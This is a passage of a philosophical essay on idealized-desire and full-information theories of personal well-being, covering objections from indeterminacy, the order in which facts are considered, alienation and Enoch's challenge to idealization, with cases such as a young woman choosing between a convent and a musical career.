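An adviser who is neither hostile nor biased may still care about things other than the actual self's good. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether the reader would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest or get an important boost to their career. Like the woman who gives away a kidney, someone could knowingly choose the forest without thinking it would be better for them. An idealized self who cared about the forest might want the actual self to care about it too, and the advice model would then wrongly count saving it as part of that person's good. As Sobel notes, Railton himself allows that an idealized person in the actual self's place might want other people's well-being as an end in itself.

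Railton considers only non-moral preferences when he defines a person's good, but Sobel argues that excluding moral preferences is not enough. People make sacrifices for their team, country or university department, and these loyalties need not be moral or self-interested. Sobel says that if he developed a wish to maximize the well-being of everyone named David, it would be neither a moral preference nor directly connected with his own well-being.

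Mark Overvold proposed a more exact filter, under which a desire counts towards a person's good only if what they want logically requires them to exist at the time. A wish that the rainforest survive doesn't count, because the forest could survive without them. A man's wish that his wife be happy is harder, since she can't be his wife unless he has existed. Overvold therefore added that the person must have the desire because what they want essentially involves them. This rules out the man's wish for his wife's happiness but keeps his wish to be there to see it.

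Sobel finds the filter both too generous and too strict. It counts a woman's desire to keep her promises, because that can't happen without her, even though people usually see keeping a promise as a limit on pursuing one's own good. It excludes her desire that her estate be well managed after her death, although this might be connected with how well her life goes. According to Sobel, Brandt considered Overvold's proposal, found it inadequate, and admitted that he had no satisfactory way of drawing the line.

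## Whether the test gives a single answer

Even if the adviser is kind and unbiased, and we can set aside every desire unrelated to the person's own good, the adviser still has to say which of the lives open to that person would be best. In the 1994 paper that raised the worry about damaged lives, Sobel also argues that no idealized self could compare those lives in a way that settles the question. Philosophers call this problem indeterminacy, meaning that the test gives no answer or several conflicting ones.

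### Living through every life

Suppose a woman of twenty could become a nun or a touring musician. Her idealized self could read an accurate report on each life, but the report on the nun's life would convey little of what fifty years of prayer are like for a believer. Sobel holds that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them.

The simplest way to supply the experience is the serial model, in which the idealized self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But her memories of earlier lives affect how she experiences later ones. If she lives the musician's life first, she arrives at the convent remembering applause, hotel rooms and several love affairs, and never finds out what the convent is like for a woman who has known little else. She also cannot have her first kiss twice. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, imagines someone whose possible lives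 all include the year 1963. On the serial model, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination has its real effect on the idealized self only the first time, although the actual person would hear it as news in any of these lives.

Sobel therefore turns to an amnesia model, which he considers the most plausible way to provide the experience. Before each life, the idealized self forgets everything. It then lives that life as the actual person would, and gets all the memories back at the end. Campbell likens this to dreaming, because a dreamer takes the dream for reality while it lasts but can compare it with earlier dreams after waking.

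Life on the tour bus no longer spoils her experience of the convent, but the idealized self still has to compare the two lives. She could ask for a rating at the end of each. Suppose the nun gives her life 9 out of 10, thinking of how close she came to God, and the musician gives hers 7, thinking of the songs she will leave behind. We can't conclude that the nun's life was better, just as we can't conclude that an essay given a 9 by one teacher is better than one given a 7 by a stricter teacher. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare the well-being of two people. Allan Gibbard, whom Rosati cites, defends the nineteenth-century view that the difficulty arises just as much within one person's life.

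Alternatively, the idealized self could wait until the amnesia lifts and judge all the lives from one standpoint. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. She would remember the nun's certainty, but she would also remember many other lives in which she managed without it, and the certainty might now strike her as naive. He also suspects the process might drive her mad. crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser consider requiring her to stay sane, but anyone who could stay sane through it might be too unlike the actual woman to set the standard for what is good for her.

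The worry about madness is probably the weaker of the two, because a theorist who stipulates that the idealized self has a perfect memory can also stipulate that she stays sane. But a perfect memory doesn't provide a common scale, so she could remember both verdicts exactly and still not know how to combine them.

Verdicts can also conflict within a single life, because people's standards change as they get older. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Campbell illustrates it with Susan, who is fifty, and asks whether we should idealize her as she is now, as she was at twenty or as she was at five. If people judge best at the end of their lives, we would have to consult all the old women Susan might still become. Picking one of these Susans seems arbitrary, and combining their verdicts would again require a common scale.

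Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a simpler case. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that if you marry you will prefer being single, while if you stay single you will prefer being married. Your preferences therefore give you no stable standard for choosing. Full information doesn't help, since you already know how your preferences would change.

### Whether one person could take in every point of view

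Rosati objects that, to be fully informed, the person doing the comparing would need a bird's-eye point of view that took in every point of view they might come to have. Norlin explains the problem with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life would develop some of the person's sensibilities and stifle others. A choice between two flavours of ice cream is different, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes.

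The adviser has to be sympathetic to appreciate the sympathetic life fully, and obtuse to appreciate the obtuse one. An adviser who could do both would be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Similarly, in a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel says that the limitations idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A man may love his village partly because he has never felt at home anywhere else. If his idealized self has felt at home in ten thousand places, it may no longer be able to love the village in that way.

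Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. Real people manage something similar on a small scale. A man who leaves the army at forty to teach in a nursery school can usually say which life suited him better, but he makes that judgment as a nursery teacher. If his old pride in drill now embarrasses him, the reason may be something he has learned about the army, or just that he is no longer a soldier.

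Campbell avoids much of this difficulty. His idealized self also lives the lives with amnesia, but she reports only which was more satisfying from the inside, not which one she wants for the actual person. She compares the lives in pairs, as often as she likes, and a life gets two points for a win and one for a result that is too close to call. This scoring gives the right ranking even when life X is too close to Y to call, and Y too close to Z, but X clearly beats Z. X then gets three points, Y gets two and Z gets one.

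Campbell expects different idealized selves to agree about how satisfying a life felt, because that is a fact about the life and they only have to recognize it. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate, at the same moment, a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it. But nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream together either, and people still know which they prefer.

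Campbell's proposal is a good answer to the narrower question of which life would be most satisfying. The theories in dispute were about what an informed person would want, and on his proposal her wants no longer affect the ranking. Campbell himself points out that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that her idealized self might not want it for her. Similarly, the man who wants fame for its own sake could learn that a quiet life would feel more satisfying and still want fame. The proposal also depends on there being a fact about how satisfying each life is. If there isn't, Campbell says, the problem of too many voices returns, and he knows of no adequate solution.

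### The order in which a person considers the facts

In cognitive psychotherapy, people have to take the facts about a desire in some order because they can't attend to all of them at once. This is true even though they don't have to experience other lives, such as a nun's.

In an example with invented numbers, a man's desire for fame has a strength of 8 and counts as surviving if it ends at 2 or more. The desire loses half its current strength when he thinks about how soon the public forgets people, and 3 points when he thinks about strangers interrupting his dinner.

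> Halve, then subtract: 8 → 4 → 1
>
> Subtract, then halve: 8 → 5 → 2.5

The man's desire fails the test if he considers the two facts in one order and survives if he considers them in the other. The order matters because one fact reduces the desire's strength by a proportion and the other reduces it by a fixed amount. If both facts halved the strength, or both reduced it by 3, the order would make no difference. Nobody knows whether facts weaken real desires in either of these ways.

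Repetition would remove the effect of order in this example, as Brandt might hope, since a second round of both facts would eliminate the desire in either case. But it wouldn't if each fact drew the desire towards a level of its own, as outcomes do in the Rescorla–Wagner model of learning. Suppose that thinking about a discouraging fact moves the desire's strength halfway to 0, and thinking about an encouraging one moves it halfway to 4. If the man keeps alternating between them, the strength ends up swinging between about 1.3, after the discouraging fact, and about 2.7, after the encouraging one. With the threshold at 2, the verdict depends on which fact he thought about last, however often he repeats them.

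The testers in Sobel's ice-cream test vary the order of the flavours, and Brandt could similarly average the results over different orders of the facts. This makes sense for ice cream, because people presumably have a fairly stable taste for each flavour, which the last thing they ate only disguises. But if the order of the facts permanently changes what someone wants, it isn't disguising a stable desire, and the average may describe a strength of desire that the person would not have after any order. There are also a great many orders to average over, since ten facts can be arranged in more than three and a half million ways.

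For most desires, the order in which a person learns the facts may hardly matter. A man who would lose interest in a house on learning that it has dry rot will probably do so whether he hears about the rot before or after the garden. But the theory still needs a verdict on any desire for which the order does matter.

Velleman raises a further problem, separate from his argument that people can represent the same fact in different ways. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he points out that nobody can know everything, so a person who did would need a significantly altered mind. Many different alterations would be enough. For example, we could give a man a vast memory and let him learn everything in an afternoon, or give him endless patience and let him study for a million years. We have no reason to expect these two versions of him to want the same things, yet "what he would want if he knew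 everything" applies to both. This is mainly a problem for theories that require full information, since a fairly ordinary mind can follow Brandt's procedure.

### Choosing between idealizations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has drawn many of these worries together. People have a tangle of desires, habits and half-formed principles rather than a fixed list of ultimate values, so idealization has to make their values coherent as well as add information. Carlsmith argues that many procedures could do this, that their results may well conflict, and that it is hard to justify treating one of them as correct.

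One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealized self has full information, perhaps it should have read the novel. He may well call the change brainwashing before he reads the book, but afterwards he would say it had shown him a better way to live. The theorist can't settle the matter by checking a fact, as we could if the book had changed his mind about the date of a battle, because on this kind of theory what is valuable for the man depends on what his idealized self ends up caring about.

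A procedure that is best whatever the person happens to think would require more than full information. Someone who knows everything may still find that a principle he accepts conflicts with a strong intuition, and have to decide how much weight to give each. The facts won't settle this for him if, as many subjectivists believe, facts alone never determine what to want for its own sake.

Or we could use the procedure that the person already favours. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but people can be as torn about how to make up their minds as they are about what to want. Some people also favour bad methods. A man might sincerely prefer to settle his values at eighteen and avoid anything that could unsettle them. Appealing to what he would prefer if he were better informed would mean using his idealized attitudes to choose the idealization, and we would then have to ask which idealization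 produced them. It also isn't enough that the person approves of the procedure after going through it, since someone hypnotized into caring about nothing except stamps might be grateful to the hypnotist.

Carlsmith still thinks he can be mistaken about what to value. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake for him without picking out one true idealized self. When they disagree about something important, he thinks he has to choose which of them to listen to, and that this choice partly creates his values. This is plausible, but it leaves the decision to his actual self. Similarly, the altruist will use his current altruistic values to decide whether to trust the version of him that has read the novel.

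### Whether rational people would want the same things

None of this would matter much if every reasonable idealization led to the same desires. Smith defends a strong claim of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He says that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they take themselves to be arguing about a single question, not just reporting their own desires. He concludes that saying there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances implies that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. He accepts that if their desires would not converge, there are no such reasons.

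Differences in taste seem to refute the claim that fully rational people would all agree about what there is reason to do, because someone who likes wine has a reason to go to the wine bar after work and someone who hates it may not. Smith replies that liking wine is part of the circumstances, so fully rational people could all agree that wine lovers should go to the wine bar, whatever they like to drink themselves. He also finds some encouragement in history, because people once disagreed deeply about slavery and moral argument helped produce wide agreement.

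In *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), Sobel disputes Smith's case. Much seems to depend on what we count as a circumstance. If a liking for wine counts, perhaps a lifelong desire for fame does too. Rational people might then agree that anyone who wants fame should pursue it, without having tested the desire. If the desire is not a circumstance, they have to agree about whether fame is worth wanting for its own sake. Smith then needs a reason to think that facts and good reasoning would bring an ambitious actor and a contented hermit to the same conclusion. The history of slavery gives only limited support, because defenders of slavery held many false beliefs about the people they enslaved, while the actor and the hermit may both be right about what fame is like.

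Brandt and Railton need less agreement than Smith does. Each could allow the informed actor to want fame and the informed hermit to want solitude, as long as every acceptable way of informing the actor gave the same result. No one has established even this, and it would be surprising in the case of the novel, where the result depends on whether the person reads one book.

### What each way out gives up

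The least worrying possibility is that "rational desire" is merely vague, like "bald". Some men are clearly bald, though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become so. If a desire ends up with a strength of 2.1 when the person learns the facts in one order and 1.9 in another, we can call it a borderline case. But someone who becomes a devoted egoist after one order and stays a devoted altruist after another isn't on a borderline between the two. A theorist who appeals to vagueness has no answer for such cases, which probably include many of the decisions people most want advice about.

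Two lives may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Philosophers often test for this by imagining a small improvement. If the convent and the music were exactly equal, slightly better food in the convent would make it the better choice. Most people would probably say the food made no difference to a decision like this.

Campbell defends a different view, that when we find two experiences hard to compare, they are simply very close in how satisfying they are. To someone who thinks that playing catch with a son and eating a good Thai meal are incomparable, Campbell suggests imagining a hair in the dish, then a huffy waiter, then too much spice, until the game of catch is obviously more satisfying. This shows that the two can be compared under some conditions, but not that they were close at the start. If they had been, the hair alone should have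 been enough to decide it, and for some people it wouldn't be.

Incomparability would explain why idealized selves disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. But the theorist then has to give up a complete ranking of the person's options, and without one even careful choices can go wrong. Suppose the woman has a place at the convent with the better food. She gives it up for music, which is no worse. Later she gives up music for a convent that has worse food but is still no worse than music. She never chose something worse than what she had, but she ended up with a worse convent than the one she started with.

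We could also build the disagreement into the rule, so that a desire is rational only if it survives every eligible idealization and irrational only if it fails all of them. Otherwise there is no verdict. This rule is attractive because we don't have to pick one order of the facts or one procedure. In the numerical illustration, the man's desire for fame would get no verdict, since it survives in one order and fails in the other.

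A desire must survive every idealization to count as rational. If a desire had a 95% chance of surviving each of 20 idealizations, and the results were independent, it would have only about a 36% chance of surviving all 20. Real results would not be independent, since they all concern the same person, but adding idealizations can never make it easier for a desire to pass. Someone also has to decide which idealizations to include. If they include reading the egoist novel, the altruist's concern for other people can't count as rational. If we leave the novel out because it would corrupt him, we have already judged that altruism is better than egoism.

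In his review of Rosati, Norlin suggests more modestly that full information could be defined as everything the person is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept a theory like this. The adviser would no longer have to be a chameleon, because she would need only as much understanding as the actual woman could acquire. But at twenty the woman may be incapable of knowing what thirty years in a convent would do to her, so her preference may still rest on some of the ignorance the test was meant to remove. She would also still have to learn the facts in some order.

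The writer Gwern Branwen questions Sobel's assumption that the idealized self must never err. As Branwen reconstructs the argument, the idealized self either lives a possible life or doesn't. If it doesn't, it lacks information that only experience provides. If it lives the life and remembers others, it can't experience that life as the actual person would. If it forgets the others, its judgements at different times may conflict. Branwen says these problems rule out the models of the idealized self only on that assumption, and that without it we can use any of them.

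He adds that few moral theories could meet such a demand. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a bomb will explode if a certain program stops. Even an ideally rational utilitarian might be unable to work out whether the bomb will go off, but few people would reject utilitarianism for that reason.

Branwen is right that a theory can survive some unanswerable questions, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Sobel. The program will either stop or run forever, so a utilitarian who can't predict which is ignorant of a fact. Two equally good idealizations of the woman could disagree about the convent without either being ignorant of anything. Her idealized wants were supposed to make one of the lives better for her, but in that case they differ between idealizations. Sobel therefore doesn't need to assume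 that the idealized self never errs, only that a theory shouldn't imply both that the convent is better for her and that it isn't.

crazy88 and Muehlhauser avoid this problem by giving the test a different purpose. A definition of what is valuable for someone, they say, has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. A practical procedure for finding out what is valuable for someone can sometimes be wrong and still be worth using, much as people use a thermometer that reads half a degree too high. Their own interest is in extrapolated volition, a proposal for guiding artificial agents, but the distinction applies to anyone who uses the test for advice.

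It also makes the parliament of idealized selves look more promising. The parliament can reach a decision even when its members disagree, and no member needs amnesia because each draws on its own life. crazy88 and Muehlhauser admit that no member would have enough experience to compare its own life with all the others. They add that if most of a person's possible lives would drive the person insane, a randomly chosen parliament could produce "a vote by the mad". A procedure with these faults could still be better than asking the actual self, even if the same faults might ruin a definition.

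But a thermometer can be half a degree out only because there is a temperature for it to measure. The parliament can likewise be wrong about what is good for the woman only if something other than its vote makes things good for her, and anyone who uses this reply still has to say what that is. Brandt can't use it without giving up his proposal to replace "good" with "rationally desired". Railton may be in a better position, since on his view facts about Lonnie, not Lonnie-Plus's wishes, make clear liquids good for Lonnie. He could then say that when two idealized selves disagree, one has misjudged the facts. That is easy to believe about a thirsty traveller like Lonnie, but it is much less clear which facts about a woman of twenty would make the convent better for her than the music.

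## Why the actual person should accept the verdict

Suppose every idealized version of the woman of twenty would choose the convent for her. She hears this and feels nothing. She rarely prays, she loves playing to a crowd, and the selves who recommend fifty years of prayer have each absorbed more information than any human being ever has. A subjectivist who says the convent is good for her because of her own attitudes has to explain why the attitudes of these idealized selves count as hers.

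This is the alienation objection, according to which a verdict unconnected to anything the actual person cares about cannot be right about what is good for that person. It is particularly awkward for Railton, because he used the same idea to support his theory.

### A good that leaves someone cold

*Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins, 2019) quotes Railton's demand that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must be something they would find attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational or aware. To suppose otherwise, Railton says, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The clause about being rational or aware allows people to be blind to their own good, since without it their good would always have to attract them as they are now. But it also means the demand might be met by what attracts a self so improved that the actual person barely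 recognizes it.

Sobel thinks that being ignorant of a good doesn't by itself make it alien to a person. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, it suits him even though he doesn't want any now. Parents appeal to this kind of fact when they tell a child to try something because the child might like it. Adults ask local people which restaurants are good, and Sobel says only a genuinely weird person would refuse such advice on the ground that the resulting desires would be alien.

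These examples are easy because the person likes the thing as soon as they get it. If Zhuang's traveller David went to the music festival and spent the whole weekend wishing he were at home with the radio, it would be hard to see how the festival was good for him, whatever his idealized self wanted.

Hawkins builds her account around what happens once someone has the supposed good. She imagines Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing and is left depressed and drained by it. Samia does it for the money and sees no intrinsic value in it. Some people say that writing is still intrinsically good for Samia as she is now, but Hawkins finds this incredibly hard to believe.

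Her first proposal is that something can be intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if the person responds positively to it at that time. The response may be a feeling or a favourable judgement. She then makes two changes. People don't think about their friends all day, so a lasting positive attitude that shows itself fairly regularly is enough. And people can have goods they don't know about. The result is roughly this:

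> If S is aware of X at time T, X is intrinsically good for S at T only if S responds positively to X at T or has a lasting positive attitude to it. If S is unaware of X at T, X is intrinsically good for S at T only if S would have responded positively on being aware of it.

The second half also concerns a hypothetical person, but one who differs from the actual person only in being aware of X, whereas Railton's idealized self differs in almost every way that knowledge and imagination could change someone.

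Hawkins applies her condition only to goods a person already has. Maria, another of her characters, would thrive as a writer if she could get through the excruciating first years. Carrying on is good for Maria because of what she will later appreciate, even if nothing about it appeals to her now. Hawkins accepts that someone's best choice may be one in which they see no good, especially if it would require them to change a great deal.

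So the twenty-year-old's indifference does not show that the convent would be a bad choice. That depends on whether she would come to care about the life there, and a full-information account doesn't guarantee that she would. According to Hawkins, someone might follow her informed self's advice for years and never find any value in what it brought her. Hawkins thinks defenders and critics of these accounts disagree about whether this can happen, but agree that the theory fails if it can.

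Hawkins's condition also has an awkward consequence. If a man is so severely depressed that he can't respond positively to anything, the condition implies that nothing is intrinsically good for him at the moment, including the love of the family looking after him. It can explain why treatment would be good for him, by letting him appreciate things again, but many people would say that his family's love is good for him already. Hawkins replies that perhaps no actual depression is so complete. She also reports Dale Dorsey's view that intuition alone can't justify a condition of this kind, because too many intuitions conflict with it. The depressed man seems a good example of such a conflict, though the intuition about Samia is probably firmer.

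### Accepting the conditions of the test

Rosati asks for more than a good that engages the idealized self. In a paper of 1996, *Internalism and the Good for a Person*, she adds a requirement about the idealization itself, and calls the result two-tier internalism. If C stands for the conditions in which the idealized self forms its preferences, something can be good for a person only if:

> 1. Under C, she would care about it for her actual self.
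>
> 2. Under ordinary good conditions, she would care about what she would want under C.

Ordinary good conditions are ones people actually reach. The person is awake, sober and calm, and isn't overlooking easily available facts. She need not already want the thing in question, but she must care about what the conditions would lead her to want.

This explains why someone might accept advice from one altered self and refuse it from another. An altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist can think it over calmly and decide that he doesn't care what he would want after reading it. On Rosati's account, the preferences he would have as an egoist then don't determine his good. But he may care what he would want if he knew how a new job would affect his children, and the second condition allows those preferences to count.

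Sobel reports that Bernard Williams thought every rational deliberator has a general interest in being factually informed. This gives some reason to expect that most people would accept conditions with more information in them. Sobel rejects it as a justification for idealization, and even as a generalization it has exceptions. A devout man might regard the arguments of sceptics as temptations and decide in advance to give no weight to what he would want after studying them. He is sober and calm, and he knows exactly which books he is refusing to read. If his faith rests on a forged document that one of those books exposes, Rosati's second condition may prevent that fact from correcting the verdict about what is good for him.

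She could add requirements to ordinary good conditions, such as a willingness to hear contrary evidence. But the actual man might then reject those conditions too. The second condition gives the verdict some authority over him because it lets him decide which conditions count, but his decision may reflect the ignorance that the test was meant to correct.

A person might also accept the conditions and still dislike the outcome. A couple might sincerely agree to let a coin decide where they go on holiday and then have a miserable fortnight there. The woman of twenty might respect what her informed self would want, enter the convent for that reason, and still find nothing there to care about. Rosati states only necessary conditions, so she could add one about how the person responds to the good once she has it. Hawkins prefers her own condition to Rosati's two tiers, but the proposals seem to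 address different worries, and the woman of twenty might reasonably have both.

### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to consult an idealized self. His argument applies to any theory that explains values or reasons by people's responses under improved conditions. Sobel names Arthur Ripstein, Hallvard Lillehammer, Elijah Millgram and Derek Parfit as critics with similar complaints.

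Enoch compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a better watch is more likely to match it. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, so there would be no reason to clean the mechanism, or at least not the usual one.

Subjectivists think desires are like the second watch, because they make things good for people rather than detect a goodness that was already there. Enoch therefore asks what improving desires could achieve. If information makes the bride's desires better at picking out what is good for her, something other than her desires seems to make it good.

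Subjectivists therefore face a dilemma. They can rely on people's actual desires, which Enoch thinks is the natural choice for anyone who wants a person's good to suit that person, but then they have to say that the doomed marriage is good for the bride. Or they can idealize her desires and get a more plausible answer, but the obvious reason for idealizing assumes that subjectivism is false.

Enoch argues that a theory based on idealized desires needs more in its favour than giving the right answers. A philosopher could devise many theories that fit the same cases. The bride might have a shrewd sister who is right about every man she meets, but few would conclude that the sister's opinion makes a marriage good or bad.

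Enoch is also unconvinced by David Lewis's appeal to ordinary practice. He thinks people try to imagine their options more fully because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an answer to discover. If so, the practice supports treating informed desires as evidence of value, but not the view that they create it.

Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't count against revisionary theorists, who hold that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps most of what is useful in it. They can keep the practice of imagining options more fully and drop the belief in independent values. This is a large concession, because Sobel lists Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton as revisionists. Brandt certainly was one, since he proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired".

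A revisionist might choose the conditions in the way we could choose conditions for judging colour. Suppose we decide to call things red if they look red to ordinary people in daylight. We prefer daylight to a street lamp because people can tell more things apart in daylight and agree about them more often. We can prefer it for these reasons without assuming that it reveals a hidden redness in things. A revisionist could similarly choose informed desires because they are useful for giving advice, or because people are less likely to regret acting on them.

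But this reply would not justify every idealization. People spend much of their lives in daylight, whereas hardly anyone has been through cognitive psychotherapy, so it is less obvious why an everyday concept should depend on it.

### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel tries to answer Enoch without the exception for revisionists. He agrees that idealization makes sense only if there is something independent to get right, but he says that what the option would be like is enough. The bride can be wrong about her marriage without being wrong about any independent fact of value. Likewise, the testers in his ice-cream example only have to be right about how each flavour tastes.

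Sobel says that when someone wants an option because they picture it wrongly, their desire is in a sense for the option as they falsely imagine it. In that sense, the bride wants to marry a man who resembles her sweetheart but gets on with her, though Sobel doesn't deny that she also wants to marry her sweetheart. He claims that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", and that people mean something like this when they say afterwards that they didn't really want a thing.

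That gives subjectivists a reason to favour informed desires even before they check whether those desires yield plausible answers. If wanting something makes it good, the desire that makes this marriage good ought to be a desire for this marriage. A desire for a different, happier marriage doesn't seem able to make this one good. Sobel's reply is convincing here, and it requires no independent standard of what is good for her.

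He also mentions another justification, in the spirit of David Hume. Desires can't be true or false, but reason can discover facts, so a desire that someone forms knowing all the facts is as influenced by reason as a desire can be. Sobel doubts that most subjectivists had this in mind. If the aim had been to make people as rational as possible, Lewis and Williams should have required more information than they did.

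Sobel then disputes Enoch's claim that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thinks so because a person's good must connect with the person as they actually are. But people hate having some of their actual desires. A gambler who is disgusted by his craving for the casino may feel much more alienated from that craving than from a flavour of ice cream he has never tried. If the aim is to avoid alienation, counting every actual desire equally is an odd way to do that.

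Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which returns to the fact that these theorists let some responses determine value and not others. Someone on his side could ask why a desire's accuracy about its object should count in its favour at all. Beliefs aim at the truth, but it isn't clear that desires aim at anything similar. Sobel can reply that he needs accuracy only to settle what someone wants, though this may justify less than full-information theorists have hoped.

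### Removing a desire or redirecting it

If the bride wanted a happy marriage and was wrong only about this man, the facts redirect her desire and leave its aim alone.

Sobel discusses a referee's version of this worry, which is that the taster in the ice-cream test presumably wanted a flavour they would enjoy, and so may learn from the test only how to get it. Sobel replies that this can't be Enoch's complaint, because Enoch objects just as much to theories that use information only to find means to existing aims. That seems correct as a reply to Enoch, but it doesn't answer other philosophers who think that facts may correct only means, not ends.

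Fame is a better test case, because the man wants it for its own sake. Suppose he thinks of it as being loved by a great many people. After reading honest memoirs, he sees that fame mostly means being recognized by people who know nothing about him, and he loses interest. Sobel can say that the man wanted fame as he falsely imagined it. But that description suggests that his real aim was to be loved. Nothing he learned counts against that aim, and he might now pursue it by spending more time with his family.

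Now suppose that he has always pictured fame accurately, including the interruptions, and wants it anyway. He goes through cognitive psychotherapy, and after forty evenings of vividly picturing fame, he no longer wants it. Sobel's argument supports getting the facts right, but his original desire was already for fame as it is. The argument therefore gives us no reason to prefer his later indifference to his earlier desire, because the therapy only repeated facts he already had right.

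He might also have had a vague picture of fame, neither right nor wrong, and lost the desire when he filled in the details. It seems natural to say that he didn't know what he wanted. Such cases are probably Sobel's best chance to show that facts can remove an intrinsic desire, since the man had no other clear aim to redirect. But losing a desire this way isn't enough to show that he didn't know what he wanted. The dinner guest who pictures his friends digesting their soup may also lose a desire after adding accurate detail, even though he knew what he wanted before.

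We therefore need to know both whether and why a desire would disappear when the person confronts the facts. Sobel's explanation applies if the desire disappears because the person had misunderstood what they wanted. If it disappears because of boredom or disgust, defenders of the test need another reason to count its disappearance against the desire.

### Doing with less idealization, or none

Heathwood notes that many writers regard defective desires, such as those that rest on ignorance, as a decisive objection to theories that count actual desires. Robert Adams, for example, calls the problem "the gravest disadvantage of the theory". But idealization has its own problems, so some philosophers have tried to use less of it, or none.

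The least drastic change is to reduce the idealization. Fumagalli's less demanding standard of informed preferences makes alienation less likely, because the informed person is someone the actual person could soon become. The bride could learn a good deal by living with her sweetheart before the wedding. The pineapple case is harder, since someone can know that pineapple is sweet and sharp, judge carefully, and still not want any. They would have to taste it to form the informed preference. Reducing the idealization also doesn't answer Enoch's question of why we should idealize at all.

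Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, opposes what he describes as a consensus that a person's well-being depends on hypothetical desires. On his view, people are well off when they get what they actually want. He thinks the case for hypothetical desires rests on the claims that desires based on false beliefs don't matter to well-being and that the theory should make up for desires people lack because they don't know the facts. He rejects both claims, and denies that a desire matters less merely because a false belief caused it.

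A simple theory can still say that the bride is making a mistake. Perhaps she wants this marriage for its own sake but also wants peace, affection and companionship. Marrying satisfies the first desire but frustrates the others for years, so she is worse off overall. Heathwood dealt with the man who was allergic to cherries in the same way. The theory still implies that the marriage benefits her to some extent, which sounds strange once she has divorced, though perhaps not when she marries.

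The untasted pineapple is harder for Murphy's theory. If the person has no desire that eating the pineapple would satisfy, the theory implies that it can't benefit them, at least until the first mouthful gives them one. A defender could appeal to a general desire for pleasant food, which most people have, but would then be relying on something close to Hubin's proposal.

Hubin, who set out his view in *Hypothetical Motivation* (1996), handles both cases by counting only the intrinsic desires that people actually have. In a note that Sobel quotes, Enoch asks why intrinsic desires should count when others don't. That seems fairly easy to answer, because if someone wants snow only so that she can ski, counting both desires would count the skiing twice.

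A greater difficulty is that Hubin has to find a suitable desire in every case. A man who grew up in a house without music might hear a cello for the first time at thirty and be unable to tear himself away. It seems more accurate to say that the cello gave him a new desire than to say, as Hubin could, that he had always wanted beautiful sounds. And disappointment is only a sign that the intrinsic desire was missing. If the bride did want this marriage for its own sake and then changed, Hubin has to agree that it gave her something that was good for her.

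Dorsey argues, in the abstract of a talk on subjectivism, that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. If he is right, Sobel and Enoch have both missed this. He says that subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but that most subjectivists idealize them in the wrong way. They usually add information or experience. One alternative would be to work out what the person's point of view already is, for instance by resolving conflicts among the things they value.

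This kind of idealization would be much less alienating, since it brings in nothing from outside. It suits the gambler, whose craving conflicts with almost everything else he cares about. But it works less well for the bride. Her wish to marry her sweetheart conflicts with her wish for a peaceful home only because they would fight, and she doesn't know that. Nor does it help with someone who has never thought about pineapple, since he has no conflict to resolve.

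Eden Lin rejects Dorsey's argument that subjectivists have to idealize. In *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), he proposes Same World Subjectivism. Roughly, to find out whether something would be good for a person, we should consider the attitude they would have toward it in the situation where they get it. We don't need to imagine them as better informed or more rational than they would be then.

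This view handles both of the original examples well. The person likes the pineapple in the situation where they eat it, and the bride comes to wish she hadn't married her sweetheart in the situation where she does. Lin also avoids having to say that the man with the cello had always wanted to hear one. We still need a rule about time, because the bride's hopes before the wedding belong to the same situation as her misery after it. Heathwood has one that would help. As Hawkins explains, he uses "desire" for a favourable attitude that a person has towards something while it is happening, which excludes the bride's earlier hopes. But Hawkins doubts that the result is still a desire theory, since it closely resembles a theory on which what matters is having experiences one likes.

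If we consult people in the situation they end up in, we also accept attitudes that the situation has shaped. Suppose the bride stays, stops expecting affection, and after ten years is sincerely glad that she married. Lin's view seems to imply that the marriage is then good for her. Sobel's test might not help, because by then she knows exactly what the marriage is like.

The chess player may be the hardest case for anyone who wants to do without idealization. He enjoys his Thursday evenings, values them, and will never learn that his friend despises him. If we consider only his actual attitude to the evenings, they are good for him. To deny this without idealizing, we would have to say that he actually wants his friend's affection and isn't getting it. That may well be true, but the obvious way to check is to ask whether he would still want the evenings if he knew about the contempt. A full-information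 theorist would ask the same question, although here the chess player's answer would only be evidence of what he already wants.

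## Desires whose object turns out not to exist or to be something else

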